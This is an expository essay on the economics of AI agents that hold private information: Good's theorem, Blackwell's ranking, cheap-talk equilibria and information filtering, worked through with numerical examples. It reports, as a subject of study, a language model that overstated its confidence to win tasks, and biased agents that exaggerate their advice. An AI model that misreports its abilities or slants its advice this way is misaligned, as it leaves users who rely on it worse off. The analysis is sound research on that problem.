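# When an AI agent knows more than its user: how private information can leave the user worse off

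## The user's decision problem with and without an informed agent

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a large language model, that advises a person or carries out tasks for her. The agent often has information relevant to her choice that she cannot see. Economists call this private information. In their standard example, the seller of a used car knows its quality but the buyer does not. The user of an AI agent is in a position similar to the buyer's, except that the better-informed party nominally works for her.

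A theorem of decision theory shows that information is at worst useless to someone who gathers it herself and then decides alone. When an agent holds the information instead, this result requires further conditions. Each of them can fail, so a better-informed agent may leave the user worse off.

The user is the person whose payoff is at stake. Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024) argue in *Generative AI as Economic Agents* that economists should often model an AI system like a human consultant, with its own information and preferences, rather than as a tool that merely makes work cheaper. Here, saying that the agent "knows" a fact means only that its messages can depend on that fact, and saying that it "prefers" one message to another means only that its training has shaped it to produce the first. In their model, the agent can only send messages, while the user makes (or can veto) every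 choice that affects her payoff. She does not control the agent's preferences, which may differ from hers.

The agent may know something the user doesn't about the world (such as which tone suits an email), a third party's offer (such as whether a product has the features she needs), or itself. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an agent that privately observes its own probability of completing a task and then reports how confident it is. The user can do the task herself, which takes effort but never fails, or pay a smaller fee and let the agent try. The same mathematics covers all these cases because in each the payoff of the user's actions depends on a fact she doesn't know.

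### States, actions and payoffs

That fact is called the state. A decision problem consists of the possible states, the actions open to the user, a payoff for each action in each state, and a prior, which is the probability she gives each state before she learns anything. She picks the action with the highest expected payoff, which is the average of the action's payoffs weighted by the probabilities of the states.

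A user chooses between two actions without knowing which of two equally likely states holds. Action 1 pays her 2 in state 1 and nothing in state 2. Action 2 pays her 4 in state 2 and nothing in state 1. She expects ½ × 2 = 1 from action 1 and ½ × 4 = 2 from action 2, so she takes action 2, and her expected no-agent payoff is 2. If an agent observed the state and she could see everything it saw, she would take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. Her expected full-information payoff is therefore ½ × 2 + ½ × 4 = 3.

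*What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) studies the largest possible ratio of the informed payoff to the uninformed payoff, over all nonnegative payoffs. For a buyer who faces a good car or a lemon with equal probability, the paper finds that a perfect inspection can at most double her expected payoff. The same bound holds for the two-state example, where full information multiplies the payoff by 1.5.

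Many messages shift the user's beliefs without making her certain of the state. Her posterior is the probability she gives a state after taking a message into account. If p is her posterior for state 1, action 1 has an expected value of 2p to her and action 2 has an expected value of 4(1 − p), so she switches to action 1 only when p exceeds 2/3. She needs fairly good evidence to switch because action 2 is worth 4 in state 2, while action 1 is worth only 2 in state 1.

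### Why free information cannot hurt someone who decides alone

Suppose the user gets a free signal that indicates the correct state with probability 3/4, whichever state holds. When it indicates state 1, her posterior for state 1 is 3/4, which is above 2/3, so she takes action 1. When it indicates state 2, she takes action 2. The table shows what each action contributes to her expected payoff after each signal. Each contribution is the probability that the signal and the matching state occur together, times the payoff.

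| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal points to state 1 | 3/8 × 2 = 0.75 | 1/8 × 4 = 0.50 |
| Signal points to state 2 | 1/8 × 2 = 0.25 | 3/8 × 4 = 1.50 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Without the signal, the user has to choose the same column in both rows, and the better column sums to 2. With the signal, she can choose the better cell in each row, 0.75 and 1.50, for a total of 2.25.

Nothing in the argument depends on these numbers. Write f(j, k) for the contribution of action j on reading k. The informed payoff is the left side of the following line and the uninformed payoff is the right side:

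Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The inequality holds for any table because an informed user can choose the same column in every row. The left side is strictly larger unless one action is best on every reading.

I. J. Good showed in a three-page note in 1967 that free knowledge never lowers expected utility. He was answering A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer to act on a probability that rests on a great deal of evidence rather than one that rests on little, if each is correct relative to its evidence. The result is usually called "Good's theorem", but Ramsey (1990) had already proved it in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note published sixty years after his death. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a closely related argument in a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and L. J. Savage gave an independent proof in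 1954.

The guarantee applies to the expected payoff before the reading arrives, so the user can still do worse on a particular day by following the signal. With probability 1/8, the state is 2 but the signal points to state 1, and she loses the payoff of 4 she would have received by ignoring it.

### When one source is more informative than another

An informative signal has no value to the user if it never changes her action. If a second device relays the first device's reading but flips it at random 30 per cent of the time, the relayed reading is right with probability 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.6. Even when it points to state 1, her posterior for state 1 is only 0.6, below the 2/3 she needs to switch from action 2. She therefore takes action 2 whatever the reading, and her expected payoff returns to 2.

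Statisticians call the relayed reading a garbling of the original, because one can produce it by adding noise to the original, without looking at the state again. In David Blackwell's general ranking, which builds on this idea, one source is more informative than another if one can produce the second by adding noise to the first. By his theorem, this holds exactly when every decision maker, whatever her prior and payoffs, expects to do at least as well with the first source as with the second. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved that noise never makes a source more useful. He also proved the converse for two states but left the general case open. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credited Sherman and Stein with the equivalence for experiments with finitely many outcomes and removed that restriction.

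The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) compares one reading of the 3/4 signal with two independent readings. One reading is a garbling of two, because the user can reproduce it by forgetting the second, so two readings can't be worse. Whether they are better depends on the stakes. If every match has a payoff of 1, the second reading doesn't help, because agreement only confirms the choice she would have made anyway and disagreement leaves her at even odds, where both actions are equally good. With stakes of 2 and 4, the second reading is useful because action 2 is the better choice when the readings disagree, and her expected payoff rises from 2.25 to about 2.44.

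Blackwell's criterion does not rank many pairs of sources. If one shopping assistant knows only whether a laptop is reliable and another knows only whether it is light, neither is more informative than the other, and which is more useful depends on what the buyer cares about.

The criterion limits how much advice can be worth. An agent's reporting rule fixes what it reports given what it has observed, perhaps with some randomness. Under any such rule, the message is a garbling of the agent's private information, so it cannot be worth more to the user than seeing that information herself. When the conditions of Good's theorem hold, free advice also cannot leave her worse off than having no agent. Her payoff then lies between her no-agent payoff and her full-information payoff, which are 2 and 3 in the two-state example. An agent that sees the state but reports it correctly only three times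 in four gives her 2.25.

### An ordinary gain: the email example

In their first worked example, Immorlica and colleagues describe a case in which the agent helps the user. A user writing an email must choose between two styles, each equally likely to be the right one. Her payoff is 5 if she chooses the right style and -10 if she chooses the wrong one. She can work out the right style herself, which reduces her payoff by 4 because of the effort, or ask an AI agent, which reduces it by 1. The agent has a signal that is right 90 per cent of the time, and it reports the signal truthfully because its own reward depends on naming the correct style.

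If she asks the agent and follows its advice, her expected payoff is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 2.5, after subtracting 1 for asking. Without the agent, she can guess, with an expected payoff of ½ × 5 − ½ × 10 = −2.5, or think, with a payoff of 5 − 4 = 1. She would therefore think, so the agent raises her expected payoff by 1.5. If the agent were right with probability q, her expected payoff from asking and following its advice would be 15q − 11, so asking is better than thinking when q is above 0.8. Below that, she would think instead and still get 1.

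The user gains from the agent even though her emails get worse. Every email had the right style when she had to think about it, but now one in ten has the wrong style. The average value of an email, before subtracting her effort and the fee, falls from 5 to 3.5. She gains because she avoids the effort of thinking, which counts as 4, but an employer who sees only the emails would notice the decline.

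Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study this second measure, the quality of the final decision, ignoring the cost of reaching it. They prove that with only two states, AI advice never lowers quality if the user can choose any amount of further checking and its cost depends on how much uncertainty it removes. Quality does fall in the email example, which also has two states, because the user there must either think fully or not at all, and thinking costs 4 however sure she already is. With three states, Chen and colleagues find that advice can lower quality even under their cost rule. In their example, a decision maker choosing whether to treat a patient can become sure enough from the advice to skip a diagnostic check she would otherwise have made.

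For the user herself, effort is a real cost, and her payoff counts it. On that measure the email agent is a clear benefit.

### What the theorem needs once an agent holds the information

Good's argument is about a person who makes the observation herself. It also holds when an agent observes for the user, if she keeps the final choice, knows the agent's reporting rule and updates her beliefs correctly. This assumes that nobody else changes their behaviour because the agent exists, and that the agent changes nothing for the user except her information.

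The proof depends on the user making the final choice, because it has her pick the better cell in each row of the table. If the agent chooses instead, it follows its own ranking, and she can no longer ignore the agent.

The list does not require the agent to be honest. Ahmed and Salow show why in *Don't Look Now*, using the example of a tipster who forecasts whether a horse called Red Rum will win. The listener can bet a dollar on the horse at even odds. She doesn't have to think the tipster is reliable, but she does need some opinion about how likely a win is after each forecast. She then bets whenever that probability is above one half. A tipster she knows is always wrong is therefore as useful to her as one she knows is always right. Likewise, in the two-state example, an agent that always names the wrong state gives the user her full 3 if she knows that it does so. If she believes the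 messages instead, she mismatches every time and gets 0, when she could have had 2 without any agent.

So the user's outcome depends heavily on whether she knows the rule. Game theorists usually assume that she works it out from the agent's incentives. They look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each party does its best given what the others do, with beliefs that fit those strategies. Her beliefs about the rule are then correct. This is a demanding assumption for someone using a language model whose training she has never seen.

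Correct updating means that she moves from prior to posterior by the rules of probability. Her evidence need not be certain, since *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends the theorem to evidence that only shifts probabilities. Ahmed and Salow describe a harder case, in which someone glances at an unmarked clock with one hand and sixty possible positions. The glance narrows the hand down to three neighbouring positions, with the true one in the middle, but she cannot tell which three it has left open. If the hand is at an odd position, two of the three are even, so she pays 60 cents for a bet on "even" that would return a dollar, and loses. If the hand is at an even position, she loses on "odd". She can foresee these losses, so she does better not to look. Ahmed and Salow admit that the example depends on a disputed account of what someone learns from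 a glance. Written advice seems less exposed to the problem, since a user can normally tell which message she has received.

The theorem needs the condition about other people because it covers only one decision maker facing a state that does not react to her. In a game, its conclusion can fail even with a perfect agent. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) presents a game in which an agent that shares the user's goal and informs her privately lowers her payoff from 3 to 2, because her opponent expects her to be informed.

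The last requirement is that the agent affect only what the user knows. Good's proof assumes that an action in a given state has the same utility whether or not she has learned anything first. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader who would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography, unless she first reads a summary that names the villain. After reading the summary she prefers the biography, and the information has left her worse off. Schwarz concludes that the theorem as Good stated it is false. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, holds that supposed exceptions to the principle involve a hidden cost of learning, so the information was not free. The disagreement is partly about what to call a cost. Either way, a user deciding whether to consult an agent has to subtract the fee, the waiting time and any enjoyment the advice would spoil from the value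 of the advice.

### Worse off than what?

Whether an agent leaves the user worse off depends on whether her payoff is compared with what she would get with no agent, with a less informed agent, or if she knew everything the agent knows. In the two-state example, the user gets 2.25 from the agent that sees the state and reports it correctly three times in four. That is 0.25 more than she would get with no agent and 0.75 less than she would get with full information. It is also 0.45 less than the 2.7 she would get from a less informed but honest agent that passes on a signal that is only 90 per cent reliable.

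The full-information payoff assumes that the user knows what the agent knows, and the agent's knowledge may be imperfect. In the email example, a user who could see the agent's signal without giving anything up would expect a payoff of 3.5. The user would expect 5 only if they knew the right style for certain, which the agent does not.

In another example from Immorlica and colleagues, the baselines differ even though the agent reports nothing false. A user chooses between a safe product, worth 0 to her, and a second product with two features, each present or absent with equal probability. The second product is worth 2 if both features are present and −1 otherwise. Without advice she takes the safe product, because the expected value of the other is ¼ × 2 − ¾ × 1 = −¼. The agent knows both features, may mention only one of them, and cannot misstate it. Its designers reward it for seeming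 helpful. They score it by how much the feature it mentions would raise her expected payoff if she knew nothing about how the agent chose that feature.

Mentioning an absent feature scores 0, because the user would stay with the safe product anyway. Mentioning a present one scores ½. The agent therefore mentions a present feature whenever there is one, and a user who understands this learns only that at least one feature is present. The probability that both are present is then 1/3, so the second product is worth ⅓ × 2 − ⅔ × 1 = 0 to her, and she is no better or worse off than she was without the agent, even though it is truthful and has complete knowledge.

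The user is therefore no worse off than she would be without an agent. With full information, she would buy the second product in the one case in four where both features are present, and her expected payoff would be 0.5, so she loses 0.5 relative to full information. If the agent were scored the same way but knew only the first feature, it would have no choice about what to mention. Half the time it would report that the feature is present, and she would buy the second product with an expected payoff of 0.5. Otherwise she would stay with the safe product. Her overall expected payoff would be 0.25, compared with 0 from the agent that knows both features. This is consistent with Blackwell's ranking, which applies to what the two agents observe, because the user sees only their messages and the agent that knows more can also choose what to leave out.

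Good's theorem guarantees only that the user's expected payoff is no lower than it would be without an agent, and only when the theorem's conditions hold. Suppose the value of the good case in the product example falls from 2 to 1.9. A user who knows the reporting rule then declines the second product and keeps her payoff of 0. A user who takes the mentioned feature at face value still buys and loses 0.025 on average, even though everything the agent told her was true.

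Arghal and colleagues find much larger differences in the confidence model. They measured how a language model reported its confidence when its reward depended on being given the task, and it often claimed high confidence in tasks it would probably fail. They then compared a user's payoff under this reporting rule with her payoff from an honest agent, and expressed the loss as a share of what she would gain by using the honest agent instead of doing everything herself. An honest agent's report reveals its exact chance of success, so the user's payoff with an honest agent is the full-information payoff.

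A user who took the reports at face value lost, on average across the beliefs tested, 68 per cent of the gain from full information, which still left her better off than with no agent. But when every agent chose its reports for revenue and none was of high ability, she lost 562 per cent of the gain, leaving her far worse off than if she had done the work herself. She did better than with no agent only if more than about 64 per cent of the agents were of high ability. Knowing the reporting rule would be of limited help, because 71 per cent of the average loss came from information that the reports no longer carried, which no user could recover however well she understood the agent.

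## Why a better-informed adviser can be less useful

Suppose the user makes the final choice after hearing from an agent that ranks her possible actions differently than she does. Economists call the agent's messages cheap talk if sending them doesn't directly affect its payoff and the user can't verify them. In equilibrium, the user knows how the agent chooses what to report, so the theorem on free information applies and her expected payoff is at least as high as it would be without the agent.

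The user may learn nothing from the agent's messages. As *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) notes, cheap talk always has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information and the user acts on her prior. The agent has no reason to send informative messages if she ignores them all, and she is right to ignore them if they are uninformative.

The theorem does not guarantee that the user will do at least as well with a better-informed agent as with one that knows less. As in the product example, better information also changes what the agent tells her, and that change can hurt her more than the extra knowledge helps.

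### How much a biased agent can tell

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of cheap talk. In its best-known version, the user chooses an amount y, such as how much of a budget to spend on a repair. The best amount for her is the state θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Her loss is (y − θ)², so large errors are much worse for her than small ones. The agent sees θ exactly, but its loss is (y − θ − b)², which is smallest when she spends b more than is best for her. Both of them know the bias b.

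Without an agent, the user chooses 1/2, and her expected loss is the variance of the state, 1/12 (about 0.083). With full information, her loss would be zero.

In equilibrium, the agent cannot report the state θ exactly. If the user believed its reports, the agent would report θ + b. If she then subtracted b from every report, the agent would add 2b. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium the agent in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the state. These vaguer reports can be honest because the agent can no longer ask for a slightly larger amount. The next higher message would lead the user to choose a much larger amount, which may be further from what the agent wants.

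With two intervals, let c be the boundary. The user answers "low" with c/2 and "high" with (1 + c)/2, the midpoints of the intervals. At the boundary the agent must be indifferent between the messages, so its favourite amount, c + b, must lie halfway between her two answers:

c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = ¼ + c/2

This gives c = ½ − 2b. With b = 0.1, the boundary is 0.3, and the user chooses 0.15 or 0.65. An agent that sees a state of 0.25 wants the user to choose 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it reports that the state is low.

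Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, works through the case of more intervals. Applying the same condition at every boundary makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it (or shorter, if the agent prefers smaller amounts than the user does). With N intervals, the length of interval i is therefore 1/N + 2b(2i − N − 1), a formula that *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (2026) also derives. The lowest interval is the shortest, and its length is positive only if

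2N(N − 1)b < 1

Crawford and Sobel showed that an equilibrium exists for every number of intervals up to the maximum possible. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects incorrect statements in the existence proof, and the theorem still holds.

The user's loss follows from the lengths. When she knows only that the state lies in an interval of length ℓ, she chooses the midpoint and her expected squared error is ℓ²/12. The state falls in that interval with probability ℓ, so the interval adds ℓ³/12 to her expected loss. Adding up all N intervals gives

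loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The term 1/(12N²) is what the user would lose if the N intervals were equally long. The other term is the extra loss from their being unequal. The agent's bias makes the intervals longer at higher states, so its advice is vaguest there.

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | User's expected loss | Share of the no-agent loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 96% |
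| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 | 0% |

With b = 0.1, at most two intervals are possible, because three would require 2 × 3 × 2 × b to be below 1, and it is 1.2. The loss is 1/48 + 0.01, or about 0.031. With b = 0.2 there are still two intervals, but the boundary falls to 0.1, so the agent says "high" nine times in ten. The loss rises to 1/48 + 0.04, or about 0.061. At b = 1/4 the boundary reaches 0 and the lower interval vanishes, so nothing the agent says can help the user, even though it still knows the state exactly.

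The agent is also worse off. In any of these equilibria, its expected loss is the user's loss plus b², because the user's choices are on average neither too high nor too low for her. Before the agent sees the state, both therefore prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals, and would do better still if the agent could commit to reporting exactly. Without that commitment, the agent has an incentive to exaggerate once it has seen the state, and the user knows this.

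The table assumes that the adviser and user meet once and settle on the most informative equilibrium. The user can do better in a long relationship. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies very patient parties who repeat the game and keep only to arrangements that they would not both want to renegotiate. Under the best such arrangement for the user, her average loss stays below about 0.017 however large the adviser's bias.

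### An agent that learns what to say by trial and error

An agent that learns its messages through training may never settle into one of these equilibria. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) replaces the agent in the Crawford–Sobel model with a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of the reward from each message in each state, usually sends a message with a high estimate, and occasionally sends one at random. At every step, the user knows the algorithm's current reporting rule and responds to it as well as she can, without trying to influence what it learns.

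When the algorithm had the same goal as the user, it learned to communicate even if its first messages were meaningless. In simulations with 21 possible states, it delivered between 98 and 99.7 per cent of the gain available from full information. The shortfall was partly due to the algorithm's random experiments. Because any message might be an experiment, the user responded a little cautiously, and the algorithm learned to exaggerate to compensate. It ended up using the same message for several states near each end of the scale.

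Calvano and colleagues proved that when the algorithm is biased, no reporting rule is stable, not even the interval equilibria. In their simulations, the algorithm sent a single message for all states above some threshold. Below the threshold it came close to revealing each state, but the message it used for each one kept changing. In each state it could gain by sending the message for the state just above. The user then adjusted how she read the messages, and the algorithm began to exaggerate again. Both the algorithm and the user did better than in the best equilibrium of the original model.

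The interval formula may therefore overstate what a user loses to a trained agent with a known bias. But the result depends on the user keeping up with changes in what the agent's messages mean. Calvano and colleagues also allow her to learn the meanings gradually, as long as she learns faster than the algorithm changes. If she fell behind, she would read inflated messages by their old meanings and choose amounts too high for her. The algorithm is also far simpler than a language model, and Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how widely their results apply.

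### The same bias with a less informed agent

In the equilibrium with b = 0.2, the user loses 0.061 with an agent that sees the state exactly. Suppose she replaces it with an equally biased agent that can tell only whether the state is above or below 1/2. If she believes its reports, she chooses 1/4 after "low" and 3/4 after "high".

When this agent sees that the state is low, the best amount for the user is 1/4 on average, so the agent's preferred amount is 0.45. That is 0.2 from 1/4 and 0.3 from 3/4, so the agent does best to report "low". When the state is high, it prefers a large amount anyway. It is therefore honest in both cases, and the user's loss is 1/48, or about 0.021, which is about a third of her loss with the fully informed agent.

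The fully informed agent could send the same two messages but would use them differently. In a state of 0.4, it would want the user to choose 0.6, which is closer to 3/4 than to 1/4. As long as the user kept choosing 1/4 and 3/4, the agent would say "high" in every state above 0.3. Once the user understood this, she would answer "high" with only 0.65, but then the agent would say "high" in every state above 0.2. The boundary would keep falling until it reached 0.1. The less informed agent can't exaggerate selectively, because it can't tell a state of 0.4 from a state of 0.1.

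The smaller the agent's bias, the more it can know and still report honestly. Suppose it knows only which of N equal intervals contains the state. Neighbouring messages then lead to amounts 1/N apart, and the agent reports honestly as long as b is at most half that distance. With b = 0.1, it can know which quarter of the scale the state is in. The user then loses 1/192, or about 0.005, compared with 0.031 when the agent knows the exact state.

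Ivanov (2010), in *Informational control and organizational design*, studied such limits on an expert's precision in general. Earlier work had found that when the two parties' preferences are fairly close, the user does better by letting a perfectly informed expert decide than by hearing its advice and deciding herself. Ivanov showed that this ranking reverses if the user can limit what the expert learns. With b = 0.2, for example, her loss from handing over the decision would be b² = 0.04, about twice her loss with the agent that knows only "low" or "high".

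### Green's example: one extra observation

The Crawford–Sobel agent always wants more than the user does. Better information can also hurt the user when the two agree in most cases. *Statistical Decision Theory Requiring Incentives for Information Transfer* (Green, 1982) shows this with the user's payoffs from the two-state example. Action 1 gives her 2 in state 1, and action 2 gives her 4 in state 2. Green's agent also wants the action to match the state, but it receives 4 for a match in state 1 and 2 for a match in state 2.

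Let p be the probability of state 1. As before, the user prefers action 1 when p is above 2/3. The agent prefers it when 4p > 2(1 − p), which means when p is above 1/3. They agree when the evidence is strong in either direction and disagree only when p is between 1/3 and 2/3.

Suppose first that the agent has the familiar signal that is right three times in four. Its posterior probability for state 1 is either 3/4 or 1/4, with equal chance. At 3/4 the agent and the user both want action 1, and at 1/4 they both want action 2. The agent has no reason to mislead the user, so she gets 9/4 on average, the same as if she saw the signal herself.

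The agent now gets a follow-up test, which it runs only when the signal points to state 2. If the state is 2, the test confirms it with probability 2/3. If the state is 1, the test never confirms state 2. The posterior probability of state 1, which was 1/4 before the test, falls to 0 if the test confirms state 2 and rises to 1/2 if it doesn't, and these two results are equally likely. The agent's possible posteriors are therefore 3/4, 1/2 and 0, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The signal and test together are more informative than the signal alone, because the agent could reproduce the signal by ignoring the test result.

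Seeing the test result herself would not help the user. She prefers action 2 at both 0 and 1/2, so she would act as before and still get 9/4. But the agent prefers action 1 at 1/2, because it expects 2 from action 1 and 1 from action 2. So it recommends action 1 after the unconfirmed reading, just as it does at 3/4.

The user can't separate the two cases. When she hears a recommendation of action 1, the probability of state 1 is

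(½ × ¾ + ¼ × ½) / (½ + ¼) = 2/3

This makes her exactly indifferent between the two actions, which each have an expected value of 4/3 to her. She hears this recommendation three times in four. The rest of the time the agent recommends action 2, and she gets 4. Her expected payoff is ¾ × 4/3 + ¼ × 4 = 2, the same as with no agent.

The middle reading, with a posterior of 1/2, makes the user worse off. Without the test, the agent could not tell these cases from the ones in which state 2 was certain, and across all of them combined, action 2 was better for both the agent and the user. The test lets the agent identify the cases in which it gains at the user's expense.

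If the agent knew the state for certain, the middle reading would disappear. The two would always agree, and the user would get 3.

| What the agent observes | User's payoff if she sees it herself | User's payoff from the agent's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 |
| The signal (posteriors 3/4 and 1/4) | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| The signal and the follow-up test (3/4, 1/2 and 0) | 2.25 | 2 |
| The state | 3 | 3 |

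The source becomes more informative with each row, but the value of the advice rises, falls and then rises again. A user who gained from making her agent better informed therefore cannot infer that the next improvement will also help, and one who lost might still gain from a larger improvement.

The exact tie at 2/3 is convenient but not essential. If action 2 paid the user 4.1 in state 2, she would reject the agent's recommendation of action 1 and always take action 2. The test would then lower her payoff from about 2.29 to her no-agent payoff of 2.05. The agent's expected payoff would also fall, from 2.25 to 1.

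Green's result is stronger than a claim about cheap talk, because in his model the user can commit in advance to a rule for answering each report, even one she would later like to break. Green proves that with two states and two actions, her best rule either ignores the reports or always does what the agent wants. With the test, both rules give her a payoff of 2, so no commitment can bring her back to 9/4.

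Commitment helps the user more when she has a third action. In another of Green's examples, the agent prefers action 2 whatever it observes, while the user wants action 2 after one reading and action 1 after the other. She would get 0.5 with no agent and 0.875 with full information. She can promise that when the agent's report favours action 2, she will take it only 64 per cent of the time and otherwise take a third action that is bad for both of them. This risk is enough to make the agent report honestly, because the third action hurts it most in the state that a false report would hide. She then gets about 0.70.

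In *A two-person game of information transmission* (2007, circulated as a discussion paper in 1980), Green and Stokey model an adviser and a decision-maker who may have different priors and different preferences over outcomes. They find that better information may not improve welfare. *Advice and Competence* (2025) describes a similar tension between the competence of a government's expert advisers and the quality of the advice a leader can expect from them.

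In a comment printed with Green's paper, Andrew Postlewaite added that even perfect information can be harmful. His example has four states and four actions. With a coarse signal, the agent and the user agree about which of two actions to take. Once the agent sees the exact state, whichever of those two actions benefits one of them gives the other nothing. Postlewaite has the user commit to choosing between the other two actions, on which their interests coincide, and both end up worse off than under the coarse signal.

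### When better information cannot hurt

Green also found that giving the agent a more informative source cannot leave the user worse off if both that source and the one it replaces have only two possible readings. Each reading from the new source is stronger evidence about the state. An agent that was willing to report the old readings honestly is therefore willing to report the new ones honestly too, and the user's response fits the state more often.

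The two-state example follows this pattern. If the agent's signal is right with probability q in either state, the user gets 3q when q is above 2/3 and her no-agent payoff of 2 otherwise, so her payoff never falls as q rises. The theorem doesn't cover the follow-up test, because the test creates a third reading. The theorem therefore offers limited reassurance about an agent that reads documents or searches the web, whose observations can take far more than two values.

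Another exception is an agent that wants the same thing in every state, such as a shopping agent that earns a fixed commission on one brand. Whitmeyer (2023), in *A More Informed Sender Benefits the Receiver When the Sender Has Transparent Motives*, proves that when such an agent becomes better informed, the user's payoff does not fall in either her best or her worst equilibrium.

If the agent's preferences do not depend on the state, every equilibrium outcome that was possible with a less informed agent remains possible with a better-informed one. In equilibrium, the agent must be indifferent between all the messages it sends, since otherwise it would always send the one it liked best. It is therefore willing to add noise to its reports. The better-informed agent can add exactly the noise that makes its information equivalent to the old information, and then send the messages the less informed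 agent would have sent.

If an agent cares only about its commission, the theorem guarantees that the user's payoff won't fall when the agent learns more. But that payoff may be no higher than what she would get without an agent. In the two-state example, an agent that always prefers action 1 leaves the user with her no-agent payoff of 2 however much it knows. Green's agent, which partly shares the user's goals, gives advice that is worth something to begin with, so her payoff can fall when it learns more.

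### Limiting what the agent sees

If better information can make advice worse, a user might gain by withholding some information from the agent. *Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2024) illustrates this with an art dealer. The dealer has a piece that is equally likely to be an original, a fake that is almost impossible to detect, or a fake that an expert would spot. The buyer, who stands for the user, cannot tell which it is. If there is no sale, both get 0. A sale gives them the following payoffs:

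| Piece | Dealer | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 |
| Fake that is hard to detect | 1 | −5 |
| Fake that is easy to detect | −5 | −5 |

The dealer loses from selling an obvious fake because it would probably damage their reputation later. A dealer who can recognise all three types would call both the original and the good fake "original". A buyer who trusted that description would expect a payoff of ½ × 1 − ½ × 5 = −2, so they never buy, and both get 0.

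Now suppose the dealer knows from the supplier whether the piece is genuine but has no expertise in fakes. Selling a known fake would earn the dealer ½ × 1 − ½ × 5 = −2 on average, so the dealer admits when a piece is fake. The buyer buys only originals, and the buyer and the dealer each expect a payoff of 1/3. The buyer would get the same payoff with full information, so the dealer's lack of expertise removes the buyer's entire loss.

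The good fake corresponds to the middle reading in Green's example. It is the only case in which the dealer gains from misleading the buyer, and the remedy is to keep the dealer from distinguishing it from a case in which the dealer prefers honesty. The remedy relies on the dealer's concern for reputation, because a dealer who gained from every sale would call every piece an original, with or without expertise.

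Arieli and colleagues extend the idea to any problem in which the user has two actions. Their filter reduces what the agent observes to a recommended action. Among the filters whose recommendations the agent is willing to pass on and the user is willing to follow, their algorithm finds the best one for the user in time of order k log k, where k is the number of states. They also prove that any filter that makes the agent strictly better off leaves the user at least as well off as before.

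Designing such a filter requires knowing how the agent ranks the actions in each state. In the Crawford–Sobel model with b = 0.1, for example, it works well to tell the agent only which quarter of the scale the state is in. With b = 0.2, the same filter gives the agent a reason to report the second quarter when the state is in the lowest.

Sometimes the agent chooses what to find out. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, adds this choice to the Crawford–Sobel model and makes information costly to gather. In every equilibrium, the agent passes on everything it has learned, because it has no reason to gather costly information that it won't use in its messages. The user may still hear less than she would like, but only because the agent hasn't learned more.

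### When the user does her own research first

The same tension can arise when the user is the one who learns more. Good's theorem implies that free research cannot lower her expected payoff if she decides alone. But if she consults an agent afterwards, the research can change what the agent is willing to tell her. Whitmeyer's *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) analyzes when this leaves her worse off than consulting the same agent without doing the research. The research in this model is public, so the agent knows what she found.

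Whitmeyer's example has three states and three actions. We can think of the actions as a large order, a small order and no order. The agent earns 1 from an order of either size and 0 from no order. The user's payoffs are as follows.

| | Low state | Medium state | High state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large order | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Small order | 13/24 | 13/24 | 1 |
| No order | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The low and medium states each have a probability of 1/4, and the high state has a probability of 1/2. Without an agent, the user places a large order and expects 1.25.

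The agent can improve on this a little. In the best equilibrium for the user, it sends one message in low states and another in high states, and randomizes between them in medium states. The low-state message leads to a small order, but only if the agent also sends it in at least 11 medium cases for every 13 low ones. Otherwise the user would rather order nothing. There are enough medium cases because low and medium states are equally likely. The agent earns 1 after either message, so it has no reason to deviate, and the user's expected payoff is 67/52, or about 1.288.

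Suppose she first runs a free test. Half the time the result is good, and the probabilities of the low, medium and high states become 1/12, 1/4 and 2/3. Otherwise they become 5/12, 1/4 and 1/3. Without advice, the test is worthless to her because a large order remains her best choice after either result.

After bad news there are only three medium cases for every five low ones. That is too few to make a small order acceptable, so the agent can no longer separate the low states from the high ones. The best remaining equilibrium helps the user distinguish medium from high states, which is worth less to her. Her expected payoff is about 1.596 after good news and 0.962 after bad news, or 1.279 on average. That average is about 0.009 lower than without the test, but still higher than with no agent.

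The loss is small, but it occurs even with an agent that wants the same thing in every state. Whitmeyer's later theorem rules out a loss to the user when such an agent learns more, but it doesn't cover what she learns herself. Whitmeyer also proves that, in cheap talk, research can't lower her payoff in her best equilibrium if there are only two states or she has only two actions.

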